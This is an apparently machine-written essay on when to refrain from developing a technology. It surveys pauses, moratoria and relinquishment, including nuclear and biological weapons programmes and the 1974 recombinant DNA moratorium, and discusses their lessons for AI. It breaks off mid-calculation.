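# When to refrain from developing a technology: lessons from the history of restraint, and their application to AI

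## What technological restraint is and what must be known to decide on it

Technological restraint is a decision, temporary or permanent, not to develop or deploy a technology that one could pursue. States, companies, scientific communities and groups of countries that have signed a treaty can all make that decision. Much recent writing on restraint concerns artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers think future AI systems could kill or disempower humanity, while the same systems might cure most diseases. But the problem is older than AI, and many standard cases come from weapons programmes.

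Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in the magazine *Wired*, is the best-known modern call for technological restraint. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations, but he thought these newer technologies would require little more than knowledge, so a small group could do damage that once took a government. Their products might also copy themselves, so that one machine could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy rejected defensive shields as a solution. Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system to protect the biosphere from runaway replicators, but Joy objected that such a system could attack the biosphere itself. That left relinquishment, by which he meant "limiting our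 pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Critics answered within weeks. One reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), on the site Extropy.org, argued that his thoughts on relinquishment were unrealistic.

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas revisited Joy's essay. He found its account of specific dangers outdated in places, but took up its underlying question of whether people could delay or give up a powerful technology if protecting the long-term future required it. Maas thought pessimists said no too quickly, and he compiled a long list of technologies that people had dropped or delayed. He did not claim that restraint on AI would be easy or even desirable.

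### Forms of restraint

Maas defines restraint as indefinitely refraining from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. A wider definition that includes temporary pauses is more useful, because a government that stops work for two years also has to justify that decision.

*Delay* is an effect in which a technology arrives later than it otherwise would have. It often happens without anybody refraining, as when English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The absence of a technology also does not show that anyone held back. The molecular assemblers that Joy expected within about twenty years have not appeared, because nobody knows how to build one.

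A *pause* is a stop after which development resumes by default at a set date. A *moratorium* lasts until someone decides that stated conditions for lifting it are met. *Relinquishment* is permanent. When a pause runs out, the people who want more time have to win the political argument again, whereas under a moratorium the people who want to resume have to win it. One form can also become another. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper on when to launch AI far beyond human ability, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) says one way a pause could go wrong is that a brief moratorium becomes a permanent ban that nobody ever formally adopted.

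*Non-deployment* stops the use of a technology but allows its development to continue. Bostrom recommends something similar for AI in many of the cases he models. Developers would reach the capability quickly, then briefly delay full release, because researchers learn most about safety once they have the actual system to test. Joy thought the knowledge itself was the hazard, since people can copy an idea freely and nobody can withdraw it, so this approach would not have reassured him.

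Restraint also differs by who takes part. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes what one developer can do alone from what several can do together. (Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic and writes in his own name.) A developer with a lead can "burn" it by using the time for safety work without falling behind, but only for as long as the lead lasts. It can also drop out of the race, but the developers who stay in will continue to create the danger. Coordinated restraint deals with that problem, but somebody has to negotiate it, check compliance and respond to cheating.

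A country can give up a technology alone, and an international agreement can follow. Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. The United States made it alone and without preconditions, and governments later built it into the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. According to Joy, the Americans had seen that these weapons were very hard to create the first time but easy to duplicate afterwards, so an American programme would end up arming terrorists and hostile states. A country in that position loses little by stopping first and may even gain.

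### Justified, feasible, precedented

People who argue about restraint tend to confuse whether it is justified, whether it is feasible, and whether it has happened before. An answer to one of these questions may be evidence about another, but it doesn't settle it.

The most common mistake is to conclude from "it would never work" that "there is no need to consider it". In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace complains of colleagues who can imagine building a machine that remakes the world but think it delusional to get people together to stop one. She has no firm view on any particular measure, but objects that people dropped the whole subject before examining it. Carlsmith says more bluntly that if someone admits there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by slowing AI down, and doesn't intend to slow it down, then that person's plan in those scenarios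 is to die. This doesn't make a slowdown feasible. A low chance of success lowers the value of trying, but one still has to ask by how much.

Joy made the opposite error when he called relinquishment the only realistic alternative because the others were undesirable or unachievable. Ruling out the others shows at most that people need relinquishment, which may still be impossible. His evidence for feasibility was the biological weapons precedent, and he was candid about its limits. Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century, largely in their own laboratories, and radioactivity had helped inspectors monitor nuclear tests. By contrast, companies were developing the new technologies for sale, and civilian uses were hard to separate from military ones. Verification would have to be like that needed for biological weapons, on a scale that nobody had attempted.

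A past case of restraint is evidence about whether restraint is feasible now, but only to the extent that the new case resembles the old one. It does not show that people were right to give the technology up. Feasibility also changes over time. *The Closing Window* (2026), a workshop paper, discusses the events that could leave governments unable to restrain AI by the time they want to.

### The presumption that somebody will build it

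Any proposal for restraint faces the objection that if people can build a technology, somebody will. The strong form of this belief is technological determinism, which holds that technology follows its own course and societies adapt to it. On this view, a decision to refrain changes little except who develops a technology first.

Most scholars of technology reject this determinism. G. Pascal Zachary's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) describes the prevailing academic view as social construction, which holds that people and institutions shape technologies through choices that could have gone otherwise. Zachary, a historian, finds determinism nearly everywhere else. Politicians and AI developers talk of "guardrails" for a technology they assume is coming, and hardly anyone talks of designing it differently from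 the start. He takes this diagnosis from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote some 25 years ago that the public believes it must "scramble to catch up with developments" beyond anyone's deliberation. Winner also complained that scholars' methods were good for reconstructing past choices but of little use for choices still ahead. His complaint has force, because showing that engineers could have built a technology differently does not show that anyone could have stopped it.

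Even if determinism is false, belief in it can affect what people do. Zachary's example is the August 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard and signed by Albert Einstein, which warned that an atomic bomb might be possible and hinted at German interest. The letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb before Germany did. Zachary notes that the Germans never mounted a sustained effort.

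*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) presents a weaker and more careful form, the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". It concerns capabilities more than particular machines. If researchers neglect one route to a capability, either they will reach it by an indirect route, or instruments and general understanding will improve until the neglected route takes only a tiny effort.

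Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of work. Or some capability might depend on a single technology that people could develop but never do, even as the rest of science continues. The second case is successful relinquishment, more or less by definition. One can also accept the conjecture but think its condition will fail because science will stop.

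The conjecture is compatible with a great deal of restraint because it leaves open when a capability arrives, in what order relative to others, and whether anybody uses it. Bostrom adds that the consequences may depend on these things. He also allows that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time and place, or not at all. So the conjecture by itself gives a reason to doubt permanent relinquishment, but not a pause, a moratorium or non-deployment. Someone who rejects a ten-year delay on the grounds that the technology is inevitable is relying on the weak thesis for a conclusion that requires the strong one.

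### What the decision turns on

The considerations so far fit into one line. The formula is this reference's own bookkeeping and comes from no source:

V = r[(p0 − pd)L − dB] − (1 − r)S

V is the value of refraining for d years compared with going ahead now. If V is above zero, the estimates favour restraint.

| Symbol | Meaning | Step that estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| r | The chance that restraint holds: that the technology really is delayed, because others do not build it anyway | Judging whether others would build it |
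| p0 | The probability of catastrophe if development goes ahead now | Estimating the harm |
| pd | The same probability if development goes ahead after d years | Deciding how long to wait |
| L | The cost of the catastrophe | Estimating the harm |
| d | The length of the delay in years | Deciding how long to wait |
| B | The benefits forgone in each year of delay | Estimating the benefits |
| S | The cost of refraining while others proceed | Judging whether others would build it |

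The square bracket applies if restraint holds. Waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe from p0 to pd, and multiplying the drop by L gives the expected harm that the delay prevents. The bracket then subtracts the benefit lost during d years without the technology, at B a year. B counts only the difference that refraining makes; if another drug treats most of the same patients, most of the new drug's benefit is not lost. The last term applies if others go ahead regardless. The technology then arrives anyway, and the party that held back suffers a loss S. For a state, S might be a rival's military advantage. S also includes any extra danger if the rival is more careless. In Joy's account of biological weapons, S was small or even negative. L, B and S have to be in the same unit, whether lives or money.

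The bracket has a precedent in Bostrom's 2026 paper, which sets a risk that falls as safety work proceeds against the deaths from ordinary causes that continue in the meantime. Carlsmith reasons in the same way about each further year. Call the whole bracket G. It is positive when

(p0 − pd)/d > B/L

that is, when the average yearly fall in risk exceeds the yearly benefit forgone as a fraction of the catastrophe's cost. The level of p0 drops out. A pause on a technology that will be just as dangerous when the pause ends has bought nothing, however dangerous that is, and Carlsmith faults some advocates of restraint for ignoring the rate at which safety improves. If G and S are both positive, then restraint is worth trying when

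r > S/(G + S)

So the more a party stands to lose if restraint fails, the higher the chance of success it needs before stopping. A party that would lose little by stopping alone can stop even when success is unlikely.

The formula suits pauses best. Under a moratorium, d must be estimated because nobody knows it beforehand. If relinquishment holds, pd is zero because nobody ever builds the technology, but dB must be replaced by the whole stream of future benefits. The formula also treats success as all or nothing, although a rival may slow down without stopping.

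A sum of benefits and harms also omits moral considerations, such as who bears the harms. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch of superintelligence, and are less able to wait for a safer one, than people who are young and comfortable. The sum also omits rights. Joy expected verification to reduce privacy and freedom of action, and limits on research restrict inquiry regardless of what they prevent. One could assign these losses a value and subtract it, but many people would deny that rights can be valued this way.

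People also disagree about whose interests count towards L and B. Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, counts only people alive now, which makes delay look very harmful. Carlsmith calls leaving out future people in this context a glaring moral omission. Including them enormously increases the loss from extinction, though it may also enormously increase the loss from never building. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the paper's case for haste abhorrent. Replying to readers on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that he would not defend the paper's stance as the correct one, all things considered.

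## How often technologies have been held back, and why the record misleads

We can look to the history of technology for evidence about r, the chance that restraint holds once somebody has decided to refrain. How often people have refrained is not quite the same quantity, but if nobody had ever held back from a tempting technology, a high r would be hard to believe. Researchers have made two main collections of past cases, but neither can be used to calculate how often people have refrained.

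### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas compiled the larger collection. In forum comments, he put it at about 160 candidate cases, said that many needed much further analysis, and called his ratings of how strong the restraint was subjective. His Verfassungsblog essay divides a selection of the cases into delays and deliberate abandonments, and gives six causes of delay. The answers in the last column below depend on whether anybody decided to hold back, and are not Maas's.

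| Cause of delay | Maas's example | Did anybody refrain? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed an easy invention | The flying shuttle, introduced in 1733 after five thousand years of weaving | No |
| Investors misunderstood the law | Mechanised sawmills in England | No, they thought they had no choice |
| Local tastes | Electric cars in the United States | No, buyers chose another product |
| Government policy | The Tokugawa shogunate's 250-year firearms ban in Japan | Yes |
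| Political or bureaucratic infighting | India's nuclear weapons programme, early Soviet long-range missiles | Doubtful |
| Earlier choices drew money elsewhere | Neural networks, while funders backed symbolic AI | No |

The abandonments are closer to what people usually mean by restraint. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. But Maas thinks governments dropped some technologies because they judged them unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and others because of infighting or diplomatic haggling. He sees genuine concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases. So most of the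 160 are probably not examples of people giving up something they wanted because it was dangerous.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* applies a narrower test. An actor must have had reason to expect substantial value for itself from a technology, but not pursued it because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect that actor. A government that abandons a weapon because it costs too much fails this test, and so does a company that abandons a chemical for fear of poisoning its own staff. The researchers find candidate cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing.

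AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It lists about a dozen others as merely plausible, including fracking in some countries and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. The two collections sometimes classify the same case differently. Maas says concerns about risk and treaty commitments led the United States to drop Excalibur, a proposed space weapon against missiles. AI Impacts, which has not investigated Excalibur, lists it separately from its resisted temptations, among cases where actors failed to pursue their own interests.

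In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), Rick Korzekwa drew general lessons from the three investigations by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger. The main lesson is that social norms can outweigh very large incentives, especially when regulators can enforce them. A drug company that defied medical ethics would risk a fine, and it might also lose its standing in the profession and be unable to continue. Scientists have unusual influence while a field is young, because scientific communities are small and a few prestigious members can sway them. Preventing people from using a technology tends to slow its development, because producers normally learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Regulators also have a reason to refuse approval, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for refusing something good.

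These mechanisms are plausible, but the researchers picked the three cases because people had held back. To estimate how often strong norms succeed, one would also need to study technologies that were built despite equally strong norms. Korzekwa warns that he wrote the piece with somewhat more confidence than he has in its claims.

### What the record leaves out

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because some cases are more likely than others to be recorded or remembered. Suppose, for example, that people were tempted to develop 100 technologies they could have built. They pursued 60 and resisted the other 40, but historians remember all of the 60 and only 4 of the 40. Anyone who counts the remembered cases will find restraint in 4 of 64, or about 6%, when the true share is 40%.

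Maas gives reasons to expect an error in this direction. New weapons and failed arms control are vivid, while proposals that nobody built get little attention. Some decisions left no public record. In other cases, the technology is so absent today that nobody suspects it was ever an option.

One could correct for this if one knew how much less likely people are to remember a resisted technology than a pursued one. Call this ratio k. Then

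remembered odds of restraint = true odds × k

In the example, the true odds are 40 to 60 and k is one tenth, which gives remembered odds of 4 to 60. But a historian who has only the 4 and the 60 would infer a very different true rate depending on the k they assumed. If k is one half, people resisted 8 technologies and the true rate is 12%. If k is one quarter, they resisted 16 and the rate is 21%. If k is one twentieth, they resisted 80 and the rate is 57%. Nobody has measured k, since that would require counting forgotten cases. Someone might get a partial estimate by taking one agency's complete archive of rejected proposals and checking how many appear in published histories.

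The opposite error is to count technologies that were never worth building. Suppose 20 of the 40 technologies counted as resisted would have been useless or ruinously expensive. Nobody had to resist them, so they should not be in the count. That leaves 80 real temptations, of which people resisted 20, and the rate of restraint falls from 40% to 25%.

A list compiled by looking for restraint has a worse problem: it leaves out the total number of times people were tempted to develop a technology, so it can't be used to work out how often they refrained. Even if all 160 of Maas's candidates were genuine, the rate of restraint would be 40% if people had faced 400 such temptations, and 1% if they had faced 16,000. Adding more cases to the list would not supply the missing total.

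### Testing the motive

To decide which technologies were real temptations, we have to decide why people stopped pursuing them, and it is easy to be wrong in either direction. Maas worries that people see an abandoned technology and assume that it could never have worked, and that governments would have raced to develop it if it could. But someone who collects examples of restraint may attribute a decision to moral concerns when it was made for financial reasons.

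The early electric car is a disputed case. Maas writes that electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, then declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, wanted to reject this kind of explanation because the effect was too weak and depended on too many steps. He suspected batteries instead, and noted that their energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. That figure suggests how poor earlier batteries were, though it doesn't measure how far they lagged behind petrol in 1910. Tastes may also have mattered indirectly, since more buyers would have meant more money for improving batteries.

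One way to test the two explanations is to look at haulage firms with long routes, which had little reason to care whether their vehicles looked masculine. If these firms gave up electric vehicles as quickly as private drivers did, batteries are the better explanation. Under either explanation, though, customers bought what they preferred, so the case doesn't belong in a count of restraint.

### Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes

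Nuclear weapons allow a better test, because researchers have tried to list both the countries that went ahead and those that did not. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counted 31 countries that at least explored starting a programme. Seventeen launched one, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. (Another summary of Bleek's paper gives sixteen launches.) Of the 31 countries that explored the idea, 21 (68%) stopped short of a weapon, as did 7 of the 17 (41%) that launched a programme. These figures do not separate governments that chose to stop from those that others forced to stop, so motives have to be examined separately.

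Sweden had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons. Its military leaders asked for a study within weeks of Hiroshima (Jonter 2019, *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*), and the state designed its civilian reactor programme to supply plutonium for weapons as well. Defence scientists planned for 100 tactical bombs, and by 1955 they thought a Swedish bomb feasible if they had the plutonium. When Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state in 1968, it still lacked a reprocessing plant, a supply of heavy water and aircraft ready to carry the weapons, but it had most of the other things it needed. Cole's study of Sweden, *Atomic Bombast*, distinguishes the technical ability to build a bomb from the political will to do so.

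One explanation for the missing will is public opposition. In 1957, 40% of Swedes wanted the bomb and 36% did not; by 1965, only 17% wanted it and 69% were against. But the prime minister, Tage Erlander, who had originally favoured the bomb, began to have doubts as early as 1957, when its supporters still outnumbered its opponents. The division within his own Social Democratic Party probably mattered more at that stage. The head of its women's federation, Inga Thorsson, had told the party board in 1956 that her organisation would oppose the bomb publicly. Erlander responded by repeatedly postponing the decision, while defence scientists continued to study weapons design under the name of "protection research". Sweden kept open the option of building a bomb for about ten years, and opponents used the time to organise.

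Another explanation is that the bomb's Swedish supporters came to want it less. Jonter writes that the other services feared the air force would take most of the nuclear money, while the air force feared for its new fighter aircraft. The United States supplied missile technology, which gave it influence over Swedish policy. It also lowered the price of enriched uranium, which made it cheaper for Sweden to generate electricity with reactors less suited to making bombs. Swedish commanders also came to believe that American nuclear weapons protected them. In a 1960 policy document, the United States envisaged helping Sweden against a Soviet attack, though there is no evidence that it told the Swedes.

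That belief matters because a country forgoes much smaller benefits if it thinks an ally's bombs already protect it. Jonter attributes the outcome to several causes and doubts that it would have happened without Erlander's management. If he is right, Sweden is weak evidence that states will give up something they badly want, but better evidence that a long delay can give them time to stop wanting it.

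South Africa went further. It "built six nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s" (Liberman, 2001, *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*), and it remains the only country to have dismantled an arsenal of its own making. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and within two weeks appointed a committee to review the weapons. Engineers had taken them all apart by July 1991, but de Klerk did not tell the public until March 1993.

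De Klerk said he gave up the bomb because the threat had gone. A 1988 agreement had provided for Cuban troops to leave Angola, and the Soviet Union was reducing its support for South Africa's opponents. Babbage (2004), in *White Elephants*, finds this explanation inadequate, because keeping a few secret weapons would not have endangered the country and officials put the cost of the programme at only about 70 million rand a year. A second explanation is that de Klerk wanted Western governments to accept South Africa as a fellow democracy. Babbage prefers a third, that the white government did not want a future African National Congress government to inherit the bomb. She compares this to governments that join human rights treaties to bind their successors.

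Egeland, in *A theory of nuclear disarmament* (2021), reports that scholars still disagree about the role of security, but finds considerable support in the literature for the influence of non-proliferation norms. Egeland also thinks South Africa was easier to disarm than an established nuclear power would be. Officials and arms makers resisted in private, but because the bomb was secret, nobody had spent decades telling the public it was indispensable.

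Anyone who uses South Africa as a precedent has to take a side in this dispute. If de Klerk was responding to international norms, other governments might do the same. If he was disarming his successors, the case is little help in predicting what a government that expects to stay in power will do.

### Who could have captured the value

Even when the motive is clear, it may be unclear how strong the temptation was. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the AI Impacts cases demonstrate strong resistance. The value at stake was hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, but it is unclear who could have captured it, so Korzekwa could not tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

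Suppose a technology would be worth 100 to society and would cost 7 to develop, but its developer could only sell it for 5. No company will build it, because it would lose 2, but a historian who looks at the 100 may conclude that companies held back despite a large incentive. Something like this may be true of nuclear power, since many of its health benefits would go to people who don't pay for them, and of faster vaccine trials, which might not have earned the manufacturers much more. But Korzekwa also notes that drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials, and that some public institutions exist to obtain benefits that no company can capture.

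The doubt is a problem for the project because its test requires an actor who expected to capture substantial value. Until someone identifies that actor and estimates the gain, even the three investigated cases remain only candidates.

This objection applies less to weapons, since a state that builds a bomb also gets whatever protection the bomb provides. Even so, according to Egeland, forecasts from broad realist theories, which expect states to arm because nobody else will protect them, have consistently overestimated the demand for nuclear weapons. Maas would take this as a sign that restraint is more common than rational interest predicts. It could equally mean that the forecasters misjudged what was in states' interest, and that for most countries the bomb was not worth building.

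### Biological weapons

A lack of interest in a technology can be mistaken for restraint. A government can also announce restraint and continue developing the technology in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

The United States did give up its biological weapons. Before 1969, American scientists had bred pathogens to be more virulent and hardier, and had tried to make them resistant to antibiotics. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that secret field trials had shown the weapons could kill on a mass scale. A White House memorandum on chemical and biological warfare policy, dated 28 May 1969, is included in the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. On 25 November, President Nixon renounced the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and limited future work to defence. The following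 February he renounced toxins too. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* reports that the United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities.

Nixon's motives were mixed. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) summarises a case study that attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. The reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology finds it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", which weaker countries could use to offset the American nuclear arsenal. On this account, Nixon wanted those countries to think that biological weapons had little military use, although the American trials had suggested the opposite. His government was also being heavily criticised for using herbicides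 in Vietnam. Self-interest therefore probably explains much of the decision.

Britain, which had also ended its programme, then proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Diplomats had previously always negotiated about biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971 and negotiated the final wording with the United States. Both signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972.

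The Soviet government was expanding its own programme at that time. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says the programme began in the 1920s and continued at least into the 1990s. In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the programme, describes a network of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. Its hub was Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation, and the defence, agriculture and health ministries took part. Alibek calls it the largest and most advanced biological warfare establishment in the world, and says it developed over the twenty years after Moscow endorsed the convention.

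The American renunciation did not even convince the Soviets that the Americans had stopped. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that, according to the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they falsely believed the United States was doing the same. A party that honestly holds back gains less from doing so when its rival can't tell.

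A list of countries that had given up biological weapons, compiled in 1980, would have included both superpowers, but the Soviet Union still had a secret programme. This came out largely because insiders talked, beginning with the defector Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. The account may still be incomplete, because Zilinskas notes that the insiders described only the ostensibly civilian part of the programme, while the larger part belonged to the Ministry of Defence. Mikhail Gorbachev tried to close the programme, but according to *The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012), the American and British governments never obtained clear evidence that he succeeded.

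In the invented example, people had resisted 20 of 80 real temptations. If they were secretly pursuing 4 of those 20, the true rate would be 20% rather than 25%. The size of this correction depends on how easily people can hide the work. Teller's 10-gigaton bomb would have been hard to test secretly, but a laboratory that grows anthrax can look like one that makes vaccines.

The Soviet deception also makes the American case a somewhat stronger example of restraint. The Soviet Union, like the United States, already had nuclear weapons, and it still thought biological weapons worth forty sites and the risk of exposure. That makes it harder to argue that the United States gave up nothing because a country with nuclear weapons would not want biological ones. The two governments may simply have judged the weapons differently.

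### What rate a careful reader may take from the record

There is no defensible rate of restraint for technologies in general, because nobody knows how many temptations people have faced, how many cases of restraint they have forgotten, or how many of the remembered cases were genuine. The 6%, 25% and 40% above illustrate how far these errors can move an estimate, and they should not be used as a range.

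Nuclear weapons do have a rough range based on actual counts, about 40% to 70%. But this is the rate at which countries stopped short, and the world got nuclear weapons regardless. If five countries each had a 68% chance of refraining and decided independently, the chance that all five would refrain would be only about 15%. With 31 countries, it would be less than one in 100,000. Countries don't decide independently, since a rival's bomb makes them more likely to build one, and a treaty or a shared ally may hold many of them back together. Still, when one builder is enough to do the harm, r can be very low even if the rate of restraint among countries is high. A high rate is more encouraging when the harm grows with the number of builders, because each country that stops then reduces the harm.

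The rate at which all technologies are held back, even if someone could calculate it, would also be a poor guide to whether a frightening one will be. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger points out that most technologies never face a ban or stifling regulation, but that most are also not frightening. Weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of medical research often do face such restrictions, and he says that the bans "sometimes work", as a result of concerted effort.

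Most of Heninger's evidence on how long restraint lasts concerns global pauses of about 50 years. He considers this useful for thinking about a pause of 100 years but not one of 1,000. Several of the pauses began within living memory and are still going on, so we know only how long they have lasted so far.

The record does show that restraint sometimes happens. Sweden stopped working towards a nuclear bomb when it could have continued, and the United States destroyed biological weapons that it knew how to use. For any particular proposal, however, r has to be estimated mostly from the details of the case, such as who else could build the technology, what they would gain, and whether anyone would find out if they did.

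## Deciding what to stop, who must stop and what would end it

Whether restraint holds depends partly on things nobody can choose, such as how many countries can build the technology. But the people who propose restraint choose which activity stops, who must stop, and what would allow work to resume. Molecular biologists had to make these choices in 1974, when they postponed some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms.

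### The experiments that biologists deferred

By 1974 researchers could cut DNA with enzymes, join the pieces and copy them inside the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They had already done this with DNA from a frog and a fruit fly. The work was risky because *E. coli* commonly lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had given up a plan to insert DNA from a tumour virus into *E. coli*. His restraint alone would not have prevented such experiments, because two years later, according to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the scientists requesting plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on) were planning the same kind.

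Berg then chaired a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, which published a letter in *Science* in July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first was building plasmids that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to produce toxins where they did not already have it, or that would combine resistances in ways not found in nature. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The committee also warned scientists not to join ordinary animal DNA to plasmids lightly, because animal DNA shares sequences with some tumour viruses, but it did not ask them to stop.

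A biologist could therefore usually tell whether a planned experiment was on the list. The committee admitted that its concern was based on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that scientists would have to postpone or even abandon some worthwhile work.

The deferral would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. That makes it a moratorium, although Berg and others later called it a pause. In the meantime, Berg and colleagues wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up a committee to oversee hazard experiments, develop containment methods and write guidelines. They also wanted an international meeting early the next year, which gave the moratorium an approximate date for a decision, but they set no date on which work would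 resume by default.

### Graded precautions after Asilomar

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, an international group of 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and others. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that the participants wanted most of the work to go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. It described four levels of containment. In the table, a vector is the plasmid or virus that carries new DNA into a host cell.

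| Level | Experiments it was meant for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be minimal | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | The new DNA should not appreciably change how the organism spreads or causes disease | Also no pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
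| Moderate | The result could well cause disease or disrupt an ecosystem | Also gloves, filtered vacuum lines, negative air pressure, and hosts and vectors that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | The harm could be severe | Also airlocks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air, and rigorously tested hosts and vectors whose growth scientists can confine to the laboratory |

Scientists could copy frog DNA at the low level if they used the safest available host and vector. Primate DNA needed the moderate level and a weakened host, because DNA from warm-blooded animals is more likely to contain hidden viruses that can infect people. The participants continued to defer a few experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that might make a harmful product.

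The moratorium ended before anyone had measured the hazard. Berg and colleagues wrote that evaluating it had proved extremely difficult, and that they knew nothing about whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect higher organisms. Scientists had made progress on the other condition, preventing spread. At the meeting, participants realised they could breed bacteria and vectors with little ability to multiply outside the laboratory, which might make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. The participants were relying partly on these bacteria, which were still being developed.

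The NIH issued its own guidelines in June 1976. They combined four levels of laboratory containment with three grades of biological containment. For the middle grade, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA under natural conditions. So if an accident released a million such bacteria, the expected number able to maintain the DNA under those conditions was at most 0.01.

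The guidelines applied to institutions that took NIH money for this research, while companies followed them voluntarily. The participants at Asilomar had said that precautions should be strictest at first and change as scientists learned more. The NIH loosened its rules substantially from the end of 1978. By the early 1980s, scientists could do most recombinant DNA experiments with ordinary laboratory precautions.

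### Why the moratorium held

In *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause*, Fountain (2026) presents Asilomar as the solution to a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does. The National Library of Medicine calls the moratorium the first voluntary one in the history of science and says scientists observed it universally, though many protested.

Several things made the moratorium easier to keep. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and some newcomers depended on others for plasmids. Someone who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the result, and publication was most of the reward for doing the experiment. American biologists also relied heavily on the NIH, so defying the letter meant offending a funder that might soon write the rules. The moratorium covered a narrow set of experiments, so biologists could work on others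 in the meantime. A meeting was also due in early 1975, so nobody gave up very much by waiting.

All of these conditions were present at once, so we cannot tell from this one case which mattered most. The case gives little reason to think that a moratorium lacking most of them would work.

"Universally" can also apply only to laboratories whose work other scientists could see. The Soviet Union was expanding its secret biological weapons programme in the same years, and no agreement among civilian biologists could bind it. The Asilomar statement covers accidental hazards, but not weapons or whether people should alter human genes.

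The participants also settled the matter largely among themselves, although they were judging risks to the public. Cambridge, Massachusetts, brought the public in. In 1976 its city council halted the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a board of residents reviewed them, and the board let the work go ahead with some extra safeguards.

### What the absence of accidents proves

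The absence of a disaster after the moratorium doesn't show whether it was needless or effective, because careful scientists may have no accidents whether the technology they work with is dangerous or harmless. People have nonetheless drawn both conclusions.

Suppose someone in 1975 thinks there is a 10% chance that recombinant DNA is hazardous. If it is, ten years of work has a 5% chance of causing a visible disaster under strict precautions and a 50% chance under loose ones. If it is harmless, no disaster can happen. After ten strict years without a disaster, the chance that it is hazardous should fall to

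(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 9.5%
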